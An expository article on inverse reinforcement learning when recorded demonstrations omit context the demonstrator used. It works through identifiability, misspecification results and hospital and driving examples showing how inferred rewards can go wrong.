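# Inferring rewards from demonstrations when part of what the demonstrator saw was not recorded

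## Inverse reinforcement learning and what a record leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score, such as the points in a video game, and looks for behaviour that maximises it. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and looks for a score that would explain it. Researchers call the person, animal or machine whose behaviour was recorded the demonstrator, or the expert if they assume it chose well.

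Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the cost function can be recovered from optimal control decisions, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to recover utility functions from choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the machine-learning version in 1998. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, quote his statement of the problem, which is to find the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time, "measurements of the sensory inputs to the agent", and a model of the physical environment.

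The requirement about sensory inputs is easy to overlook. Many real datasets record only part of what the demonstrator saw, and the algorithms still run on them.

### Why alignment researchers took it up

Russell also proposed IRL as a way to make AI safe. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell suggested it as one way for a machine to get some approximation of human values. For example, a household robot might see its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine and do something with steam and milk. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what people value in the morning. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that Russell's later book *Human Compatible* made it a principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.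 A machine built on this principle will pursue the wrong goals if it misreads people's behaviour.

Russell and three colleagues soon found two flaws in the simplest form of the plan, which they describe in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The first is that a robot that adopts the human's reward as its own would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the standing objective of serving the human's reward. The second is that a person who makes coffee efficiently, ignoring the robot, is a poor teacher. They therefore recast the problem as a game in which human and robot share a reward that only the human knows. Both players still observe the current state of the world at every step, so the reward is the human's only private information. The game therefore doesn't address the case where the robot cannot see what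 the human sees.

IRL has since been applied to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews language model alignment as a form of IRL, because developers have to build the reward from human data. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward from 4,000 example answers, some written for adults and some for children. They trained a small classifier to tell the examples from a model's own answers, and used its score as the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on the examples had already given the model a 79.0% win rate against its original version, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. They could fit a separate reward for each audience because the dataset labelled each answer with its audience. Without that label, the differences between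 answers for children and answers for adults would have looked like inconsistent preferences.

### The vocabulary, on a commuter's morning

Suppose a commuter either cycles to work or takes the bus. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects the choice, such as the weather and the time. The *actions* are cycling and taking the bus. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, someone who cycles in the rain will probably arrive wet. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, which the analyst interprets as how much the commuter likes taking that action in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *demonstration* is a log of the states the commuter encountered and the actions that followed.

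A reward applies to a single step, but a sensible person also considers what happens later. The value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is therefore the immediate reward plus the expected value of the states the action leads to, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Cycling through drizzle might be pleasant and still have a low $Q$, because the cyclist then spends the day at the office wet.

Given the states, actions, transitions and demonstrations, the IRL problem is to find a reward function under which the demonstrations look optimal or nearly so.

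"Nearly" needs a precise meaning, since no real commuter picks the best option every time. The usual choice is the soft-optimal rule. Writing $x$ for whatever the policy takes as its input,

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(x,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(x,a')/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. Suppose that on a dry morning cycling has a value of 2 and the bus a value of 1. At a temperature of 1 the commuter cycles 73% of the time. At 0.3 it is 97%, and at 10 the choice is close to a coin toss, at 52%. Better actions are always likelier, and the temperature sets how much likelier.

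To fit the rule, the analyst looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose the log records seven bicycle rides and three bus trips on ten dry mornings. If $p$ is the probability of cycling, the probability of that exact log is $p^7(1-p)^3$, which peaks at $p=0.7$. Under the rule, $p=0.7$ means that the value of cycling exceeds that of the bus by $\tau\ln(7/3)$, or about $0.85\tau$. This shortcut isn't available for problems with many states and long horizons. Instead, the algorithm starts with an initial reward, computes the policy that follows from it, compares that policy with the log, adjusts the reward and repeats.

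Behavioural cloning directly copies the action frequencies in the log. The standard reason to infer a reward instead is that a reward can also apply in situations the demonstrator never faced. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to turn right at a particular intersection but has no learned action for one the expert never visited. Errors in a reward carry over to new situations too, so a wrong reward is worse than it looks in the data that produced it.

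### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect record doesn't determine a unique reward. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and dealt with it by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

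The soft-optimal rule removes the most trivial case. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward can't explain every behaviour under this rule. A constant reward makes cycling and taking the bus equally likely, so a long log with rides on seven of every ten mornings would be strong evidence against it.

Plenty of freedom remains, though. Cao and colleagues proved that for any soft-optimal policy $\pi$ one may choose any function $v$ of the states whatsoever, and the reward

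$$r(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

will produce exactly that policy. Here $T$ is the transition function and $v(s)$ is how good it is, all told, to be in state $s$. The formula trades reward now against reward later without changing a single choice. A count of the unknowns gives the same result. With two kinds of weather and two actions, the reward has four numbers in it. The policy fixes only two, one probability for each kind of weather, and two stay free. Cao and colleagues also found a way out: watch the same reward at work under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, and it is settled up to an added constant.

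All of this assumes that the analyst knows the policy exactly in every state. Missing context is a separate problem that more of the same data won't solve.

### Who knew what

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) split the state $s=(x,\tilde{x})$ into the recorded observation $x$ and the unrecorded context $\tilde{x}$. The demonstrator used both. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on days with an early meeting, to avoid arriving sweaty in a suit, and the log records the weather and the time but not the meetings. Ten dry mornings that look identical in the log now lead to two different actions, and no policy based only on $x$ can give the right one on all ten. The soft-optimal fit treats the three bus trips as lapses, although the commuter made none.

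In this case the demonstrator knew more than was recorded. Steinhardt and Evans, in their essay on the pitfalls of IRL for the Alignment Forum's value learning sequence, point out that a plan can then look irrational to an analyst who doesn't see why it is optimal.

This problem differs from partial observability, where the demonstrator didn't see the full state either, but the data include everything the demonstrator used. Benac and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason. For example, a commuter who looks at a grey sky doesn't know whether it will rain, and neither does an analyst with a photograph of the same sky. Choi and Kim developed IRL for partially observable settings. Their expert acts on a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. Since the analyst has the same observations and the same model of the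 environment, the analyst can compute the same belief and treat it as the state. The obstacle is that planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the demonstrator knew less than the analyst assumes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels from home to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes this person knew everything relevant can't infer that they wanted a drink there, since they would have stayed at home if they had known the café was closed. It has to attribute the trip to some other motive, such as a fondness for walks. This error can occur even when the dataset contains every relevant fact, including the closing time, because the algorithm assumes the traveller knew those facts too.

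A task in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) shows how much inferred preferences can depend on what the agent saw. The agent can see whether a restaurant is open only when the room containing it is in view. It passes a Chinese restaurant and a Mexican one on its way to a Japanese one, then turns round and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the path points to a clear ranking of Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican, but the same path fits no strong preference if it was open.

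One remedy is to infer beliefs and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with the soft-optimal rule, treating the agent's beliefs as unknown along with its preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a diner takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. The diner may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the direct route, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. If the diner firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, the route is most plausible when the diner also likes noodles a lot. Without that firm belief, the route carries no information about whether the diner likes noodles. The method therefore returns a set of belief-and-preference pairs that fit the route, which seems to me appropriate when the only evidence is one walk.

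### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue that a badly wrong reward often still predicts behavior well. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could score 100%, but small errors in how it represents the plan may pull it below 99%. Choosing by predictive accuracy, the standard test, would then select the model with the wrong reward. The mistake shows up only later, when a shortcut to the goal appears and the first model predicts that the person will ignore it.

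They consider the objection that real data is richer than this, since the way a student works through a textbook might well show that an exam is coming. They think this is reasonable but not safe to rely on, because a more accurate account of the mechanism doesn't always give better predictions. In language modelling, for example, models that treated text as a plain sequence predicted better than models built on grammatical trees, even though linguists had good grounds for the trees.

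Their more extreme example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available, perhaps because he denies the risks or is convinced that any attempt to quit would fail. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, but it may still be false, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the error.

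How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two uses of IRL. One is getting a machine to imitate a skill, where a reward that misstates the demonstrator's intentions is acceptable as long as the machine imitates the skill well. The other, which includes the alignment proposal, is learning what a person prefers, where the reward has to represent the person's intentions correctly.

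The soft-optimal rule has its own weakness, which Steinhardt and Evans show with a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. They fitted a model in which Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the model gave a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When Alice then did the work, the estimate of how much the task mattered returned roughly to its starting point, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise. A second model, which allowed for a bias towards the present, never gave a high probability to Alice not caring. The first model had only the noise term to account for Alice's delay and then the work, and that term will absorb the effects of an unrecorded diary just as easily.

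## Two treatments and an unrecorded blood pressure

Suppose doctors choose between two treatments, A and B. Patients with low blood pressure do better on A, and everyone else does better on B. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure. The doctors always check blood pressure and choose the better treatment, but the hospital's dataset doesn't include blood pressure.

Benac and colleagues use this example because two different conclusions fit the data equally well. Conventional IRL might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors choose badly. It's just as plausible that the doctors choose well and that the dataset omits their reason for giving A. The choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors, and this prior belief is the near-optimality assumption.

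Suppose two patients have the same recorded observation $x$, but one got A and the other got B. A deterministic policy over the record assigns a single action to $x$, so it gets at least one of the two patients wrong. This is true however the policy was fitted, so a larger dataset or a bigger neural network won't help. The same argument rules out any reward over recorded observations that makes one action strictly best at $x$, because that reward would make one of the two decisions a mistake.

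### How well any policy can do

How often can a policy over the record match the doctors? At each $x$ it picks one action $\pi(x)$ and matches whatever share of the decisions took that action. It can't do better than to pick the most common action everywhere, so

$$\text{accuracy}(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\,p(\pi(x)\mid x)\;\le\;\sum_x p(x)\,\max_a p(a\mid x).$$

All patients in the example look alike, so the sum has one term, and the ceiling is 75%. The policy "always B" reaches this ceiling because it is right for every patient with high blood pressure, though it is wrong for all those with low blood pressure.

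Accuracy is a fairly blunt measure. Suppose the hospital has two wards of equal size and the dataset includes the ward. In the first ward 10% of patients have low blood pressure, and in the second 40% do. B is still the most common treatment in both wards, so the accuracy ceiling is still 75%, even though the ward carries some information about the treatment.

The usual training loss does register that information. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy $q$ gave to the recorded action, averaged over all decisions, and it splits into two parts:

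$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(a\mid x)\big]=H(a\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative, and it vanishes when the two agree. What remains is $H(a\mid x)$, the conditional entropy of the action given the record, which no policy over the record can get below. In the original example this floor is

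$$-(0.75\ln 0.75+0.25\ln 0.25)\approx 0.562$$

nats per decision, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A coin toss between the treatments would score 0.693 and a perfect prediction 0. Knowing that B is more common therefore gets the analyst about a fifth of the way from guessing to certainty. Adding the ward lowers the floor to 0.499.

Adding the missing variable $\tilde x$ lowers the floor by

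$$H(a\mid x)-H(a\mid x,\tilde x)=I(a;\tilde x\mid x),$$

which is the conditional mutual information between the missing variable and the action. With perfect doctors, blood pressure removes all 0.562 nats. If the doctors instead slip on 5% of patients in each group, the floor without blood pressure is 0.588. Adding blood pressure removes 0.390 of this, and the other 0.199 is due to the slips (the parts are rounded). Unfortunately the dataset only gives the total. To divide it between missing context and slips, the analyst needs the missing column or an assumption about the doctors.

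### Frequency without stakes

The soft-optimal rule can fit this dataset. The policy must give B 75% of the time, so the value of B must exceed that of A by $\tau\ln(0.75/0.25)=\tau\ln 3$. At a temperature of 1 this is about 1.10, and since each patient gets a single decision, the difference in value is also the difference in reward. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, turning this difference into a reward for each treatment requires a convention, such as fixing the reward of a reference action in each state. If A's reward is set to 0, B's is about 1.10.

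This calculation gives no sign that anything went wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed decision rule, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the demonstrator's own.

Suppose giving B to a patient with low blood pressure does harm worth 100, and giving A to a patient with high blood pressure does harm worth 1. Someone who can't measure blood pressure has to choose one treatment for everybody. Always giving B does an average harm of $0.25\times100=25$ per patient, while always giving A does an average harm of $0.75\times1=0.75$. Yet the inferred reward ranks B higher, so a machine that maximised it would do about 33 times as much harm as one that always gave A.

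The inferred gap depends only on how many patients of each kind there were, not on the costs of 100 and 1. In the two-ward version, B's inferred advantage is $\ln 9\approx2.20$ in the first ward and $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$ in the second. The doctors therefore appear to prefer B about five times as strongly in the first ward, even though they apply the same rule and care about the same things in both.

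Adding a column of outcomes to the log wouldn't solve this, because the doctors never give the wrong treatment and so neither harm ever occurs. Imperfect doctors would help little. Suppose the doctors follow the soft-optimal rule themselves, at a temperature of 1, and know each patient's blood pressure. They give B to 73% of the patients with high blood pressure, for whom the wrong treatment does little harm, and A to practically all of the others. Overall, 55% of patients still get B, and B's inferred reward is still higher than A's, by 0.19. Raising the larger harm from 100 to a million would leave the log unchanged, because the doctors already avoid it almost every time.

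A theorem in the 2023 paper by Skalse and Abate covers this case. It concerns Boltzmann rationality, the version of the soft-optimal rule in which the demonstrator values each action as if all later choices will be optimal. An algorithm can wrongly treat a demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best action most often. That condition fails here because, for someone who has only the record, the best action is A, which has the lowest average harm, but the most frequent action is B. If both mistakes were equally harmful, B would also be best on average, and IRL would rank the treatments correctly. In this example, A becomes better on average once the rarer mistake is more than three times as harmful as the common one.

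### The soft-optimal rule as a theory of missing information

Economists justify the same formula differently, and their justification helps explain what goes wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that an optimal policy in a standard decision problem is almost always deterministic, whereas the policies researchers estimate from data are almost always mixed. Econometricians explain the difference by assuming that they observe only part of the state on which the person acted, so a deterministic choice looks random to them. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) similarly notes that two agents in the same state would have to make the same decision if no part of the state were unobserved.

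In these models the doctor gives B whenever

$$r_B+\varepsilon_B>r_A+\varepsilon_A,$$

where the doctor knows the two shocks $\varepsilon$ and the analyst doesn't. If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, the probability of B is exactly the soft-optimal formula. So the rule that many machine-learning papers present as noisy choice is, in econometrics, a theory of missing context.

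However, the theory covers only a particular sort of missing context. The difference between two such shocks has a symmetric distribution, so if B is better most of the time, it must also be better on average. The effect of blood pressure in the example is far from symmetric. B is better by 1 for three quarters of patients and A is better by 100 for the rest, so A is better on average by 24.25. The standard models also assume that the shocks are independent from one period to the next, but a patient whose blood pressure is low on Monday will probably still have low blood pressure on Tuesday.

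### Ways around the impossibility argument

The argument applies only when the policy is a deterministic function of the recorded observation and the reward makes one action strictly best. There are four ways around it, and each has a drawback.

One option is to let the treatments tie, as they do under the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell called degenerate. A single reward then explains the whole dataset, but only if we assume the doctors are indifferent between the treatments. The 75–25 split has no meaning in that case, since an optimal agent may choose between tied actions in any proportion. This is why Skalse and Abate treat an optimal policy under ties as a set of permissible actions and ignore how often the agent takes each one.

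Another is to allow randomised policies. A policy that gives B with probability 0.75 reproduces the overall frequencies exactly, but it agrees with the doctors' decisions for individual patients only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time, which is worse than always giving B.

A policy could also use the patient's history. Suppose each patient comes four times and their blood pressure stays in the same category. The first treatment is a guess, but repeating the doctor's last treatment is always right afterwards, so the ceiling rises from 75% to about 94%. The history is informative because the earlier treatment shows which category the doctor measured. But a reward fitted to this pattern would suggest that the doctors value continuity of treatment, when they care about blood pressure.

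The last exception is the most important in practice. With continuous measurements, few patients have identical records. If the dataset records weight to the nearest gram, every $x$ occurs once, every $\max_a p(a\mid x)$ computed from the sample is 1, and the apparent ceiling is 100%. A flexible model can reach it by memorising each patient, without learning anything useful. If weight is unrelated to blood pressure, copying the treatment of the patient with the nearest weight correctly predicts the treatment of 62.5% of new patients.

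With continuous data, it therefore makes sense to test the model's accuracy on patients it hasn't seen, and to look for near-repeats. Benac and colleagues use the term "decision regions" for parts of the recorded state space where nearly identical observations lead to different actions. They don't define the term formally, and how close observations must be to count as nearly identical depends on the problem. A one-gram difference in weight shouldn't change a treatment, but a small change in potassium might.

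### Other explanations for the same split

Missing context is only one reason people in the same recorded situation act differently. Each story in this table produces a dataset with 25% A and 75% B.

| Cause | What happened | What the doctors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | A went to patients with low blood pressure | The right treatment for each patient |
| Noise | A faulty ordering system turned a quarter of the orders for B into A | B for everyone |
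| Error | The doctors misread a quarter of the charts | B for everyone |
| Indifference | The doctors took whichever drug was nearer, usually B | Nothing in particular |
| Learning | The doctors tried A on the first quarter of patients, then settled on B | B, once they knew better |
| Several demonstrators | A quarter of the doctors believe in A and always give it | It depends on the doctor |

The chapter on causal imitation in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) splits the hidden variables into those the expert could observe and those nobody could. Both kinds influence the recorded actions, but only the first enters the reward. Blood pressure is of the first kind, and the faulty ordering system is of the second. An analyst who has only a column of treatments cannot tell their effects apart.

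When the demonstrations come from several doctors, the doctor's name is also an unrecorded variable, and adding it would lower the entropy floor just as adding blood pressure does. So even a large drop in the floor doesn't show whether the doctors differed in what they knew or in what they wanted.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives precise results for demonstrators who are still learning, when an observer sees their actions but not the rewards they receive. When the only assumption is that the learner's average shortfall against the best choice shrinks to zero over time, the observer can identify the best action simply by treating the learner's last action as the right one at each step. The observer can't recover how much better that action is. For any method of estimating the rewards themselves, there is a learner of this kind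 for whom the average error never goes away. If the learner follows the soft-optimal rule and its estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, the action frequencies do reveal the sizes of the rewards, up to a convention about their total. Once again, the observer can recover the sizes only by assuming a link between value and frequency.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If an algorithm learns both the reward and the account of the demonstrator from a single stream of behaviour, and favours the simplest combination, there will always be degenerate solutions. For example, "B is better and the doctors are careless", "the doctors are flawless and know something we don't" and "the doctors want nothing and follow a habit" can all predict the same treatments.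 Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the log, and later sections describe several kinds.

### When a consistent record is still incomplete

Inconsistent actions don't prove that context is missing, and the converse fails too. Consistent actions don't prove that the record is complete.

The hidden variable may not vary. If the hospital admits only patients with high blood pressure, the doctors give B every time, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%, the entropy floor is zero, and the record looks perfect by every measure so far. Soft-optimal IRL then has no finite solution, because a larger advantage for B always fits slightly better. Any reward it returns will strongly favour B, even for patients with low blood pressure admitted later.

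A recorded variable may also be a proxy for the hidden one. Suppose patients come by ambulance exactly when their blood pressure is low, and the dataset records how each patient arrived. The treatment is then perfectly predictable from the record, and IRL will infer that A is better for people who come by ambulance. The conditional mutual information between blood pressure and treatment, given the record, is zero, even though the doctors base every decision on blood pressure alone. The mistake becomes visible only when someone with high blood pressure arrives by ambulance.

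Something similar happened in a cancer-treatment simulator that Benac and colleagues used to test their method for measuring missing context. The simulated expert decides each month whether to give chemotherapy, and the full state includes the drug concentration and the amounts of three kinds of tumour tissue. Conventional IRL given only the month still matched 87.87% of the expert's decisions, because the trajectories mostly came from one type of patient and the month roughly predicted the state of the tumour. A reward based only on the month would be a poor guide to treating a patient whose tumour grew at a different speed.

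Finally, a hidden variable can change how much a choice matters without changing the choice itself. If B is right for every patient but far more urgent for some, the doctors always give B and the difference doesn't appear in the log. The entropy measures detect missing context only where it changes an action.

### Do small errors in the model matter?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right. These errors would be tolerable if a slightly wrong model always led to only a slightly wrong reward, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

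Skalse and Abate gave a mostly discouraging answer in 2023. An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann-rational model does better when the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies, as the theorem about most frequent actions shows. If the reward must rank all policies correctly, the model is robust only to a wrong temperature. These results treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so even a tiny discrepancy counts as a failure.

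Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, removed that limitation by measuring how far apart two rewards are. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, however else they differ, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

With this measure they proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including the soft-optimal models, can guarantee that a small error in the policy leads to only a small error in the reward. For example, a soft-optimal doctor at a temperature of 1, choosing between treatments A and B, gives B 50.25% of the time if B is better by 0.01. If A is better by 0.01, the doctor gives B 49.75% of the time, so opposite rewards produce nearly the same behaviour.

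The theorem still holds if every reward must have some fixed size, so it matters for more than people who barely care. Part of a reward can be large without affecting choices, like the trade between reward now and reward later in Cao and colleagues' formula. A tiny preference can be added to a large part like this, so a minimum size for the whole reward doesn't exclude it.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also proves that if the algorithm assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, the worst-case error is at least 0.5, however small the mistake. Its example is an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. Adding a bonus of $\gamma_1x$ for going to the stop and a charge of $x$ for leaving it doesn't change behaviour at a discount factor of $\gamma_1$, because the two cancel exactly. At $\gamma_2$ they leave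 a difference of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)x$, and $x$ can be as large as one likes. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and an $x$ of 1,000, they add 10 points to the value of stopping. The paper proves a similar result for a wrong transition function, which matters for missing context because treatment effects estimated without blood pressure come from different kinds of patients for A and for B.

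Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they also prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the assumed model for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. But to construct this demonstrator they had to change the action probabilities at exactly the points in the dataset, and they think real people are unlikely to behave like that.

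Their positive result is a bound. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's actual policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, both under the true reward. Halve the error in the model of the person and the guaranteed limit on the reward error halves as well. The bound needs two conditions. A unique reward must fit the data best, and both policies must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with $c$ measuring how strongly. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never switches them to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails,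 so it isn't automatic.

The researchers also tested the idea in simulation, first in small grid worlds and then in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* reports that when simulated players were short-sighted or misjudged the physics, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the size of the bias. For a more realistic test, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed model of the player moved from near-optimal play towards this human policy.

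Hong and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. This doesn't contradict the other side's result on discounting, because the theorems concern different sets of rewards. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the unknown reward is a single number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. The bonus-and-charge trick needs a reward that can vary freely from one transition to the next, which the assumption of a unique best fit rules out. The constants in their bound are also large. At discount factors near 0.99, the limit on the policy error is about 20,000 times the error in the discount factor, multiplied by the number of actions and the largest possible reward.

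Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, that a small difference in parameters can mean a large difference in which actions are best, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. These criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. But the theorems of Skalse and Abate describe the worst case, in which a single contrived pair of rewards can invalidate a guarantee. They accept that the results may improve if one knows in advance what sort of reward to expect.

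A wrong model of the person can make reward inference worse. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested inference on a simulated irrational person, using either the correct model of the irrationality or a default assumption of Boltzmann rationality. The default assumption harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon. Under the default model, that choice implies that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one.

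In the two-treatment example, however, missing context is not a small error. The average divergence between the doctors' actual policy and the best policy over the record is 0.562 nats, as before, so even the optimistic bound wouldn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. Strictly, the bound doesn't apply to these doctors, because they choose correctly every time and their choices don't respond to the size of the reward.

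The same problem affects a more recent guarantee. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the environments in which it observes the expert, and they assume that the reward is linear in known features. If the expert departs from the assumed decision rule, their guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. To an analyst who thinks the hospital's record is complete, the doctors seem to give B to a random three quarters of their patients. Doctors who really did that would cause average harm of about 18.9 per patient, compared with 0.75 for always giving A and zero for the actual doctors.

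## A driver who sees a brake light the camera misses

The hospital's dataset contained treatments but no outcomes. Missing context can make IRL fail even when the data includes outcomes and the analyst already knows which ones the demonstrator wanted. In the standard example, drones film a highway from above, and an engineer wants to use the footage to teach a car when to accelerate. The footage shows the speed and position of every car but not the tail lights, which drivers watch closely.

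*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses this case to show that an exact copy of a perfect driver can still drive badly. The brake light is an unobserved confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable that affects both the action and the outcome. It prompts the driver to slow down and signals that the gap to the car in front is about to shrink.

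A causal diagram of this situation has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Let $X$ be the driver's action, $Y$ the result and $L$ the light. There is an arrow $X\to Y$ because the action affects the result, an arrow $L\to X$ because the driver reacts to the light, and an arrow $L\to Y$ because the right speed depends on whether the car in front is braking. The recorded speeds and positions, $Z$, also influence both $X$ and $Y$. The diagram doesn't show how strong these influences are.

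### One light and one pedal

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) reduce the case to two variables recorded in the footage, $X$ and $Y$, and a hidden one, $U$. The car in front brakes half the time, and $U=1$ when it does. The driver accelerates ($X=1$) exactly when the car in front isn't braking, so $X=\neg U$. The distance between the cars is good ($Y=1$) when the driver accelerates behind a car that isn't braking or holds back behind one that is. This means $Y=1$ when exactly one of $X$ and $U$ is 1, written $Y=X\oplus U$. The reward is $\alpha Y$, where $\alpha$ is an unknown positive number.

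The driver always gets it right, so $Y$ is always 1 and the driver earns $\alpha$ on average.

The driver accelerates half the time, so behavioural cloning produces a policy that tosses a coin. If $\pi(1)$ is the probability that a policy accelerates, its average result is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]=\pi(1)\,P(U=0)+\pi(0)\,P(U=1)=0.5\,\pi(1)+0.5\,\pi(0)=0.5.$$

The clone therefore earns $0.5\alpha$. Every other policy that can't see the light earns the same, so the shortfall comes from the camera rather than the cloning.

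Ordinary IRL fails in a more misleading way. Bareinboim and colleagues use a version that treats the problem as a game. One player chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses whichever plausible reward makes the demonstrator look best by comparison:

$$\nu^*=\min_\pi\max_{\alpha>0}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Y]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y].$$

If this gap is zero or negative, the policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward the analyst considers possible. The first term is easy, because $Y$ is always 1 in the footage. The second requires a prediction of what would happen under a new policy, and ordinary IRL takes that prediction from averages in the record:

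$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]\approx\pi(0)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=0]+\pi(1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=1].$$

The driver in the footage accelerated only when the car in front wasn't braking and held back only when it was, so $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=1]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=0]=1$. The prediction is then $\pi(0)+\pi(1)=1$ for any policy, and the gap is $\alpha-\alpha=0$. By this calculation, every policy is as good as the expert's. The algorithm could therefore return "always accelerate", which earns $0.5\alpha$ because it is wrong whenever the car in front brakes.

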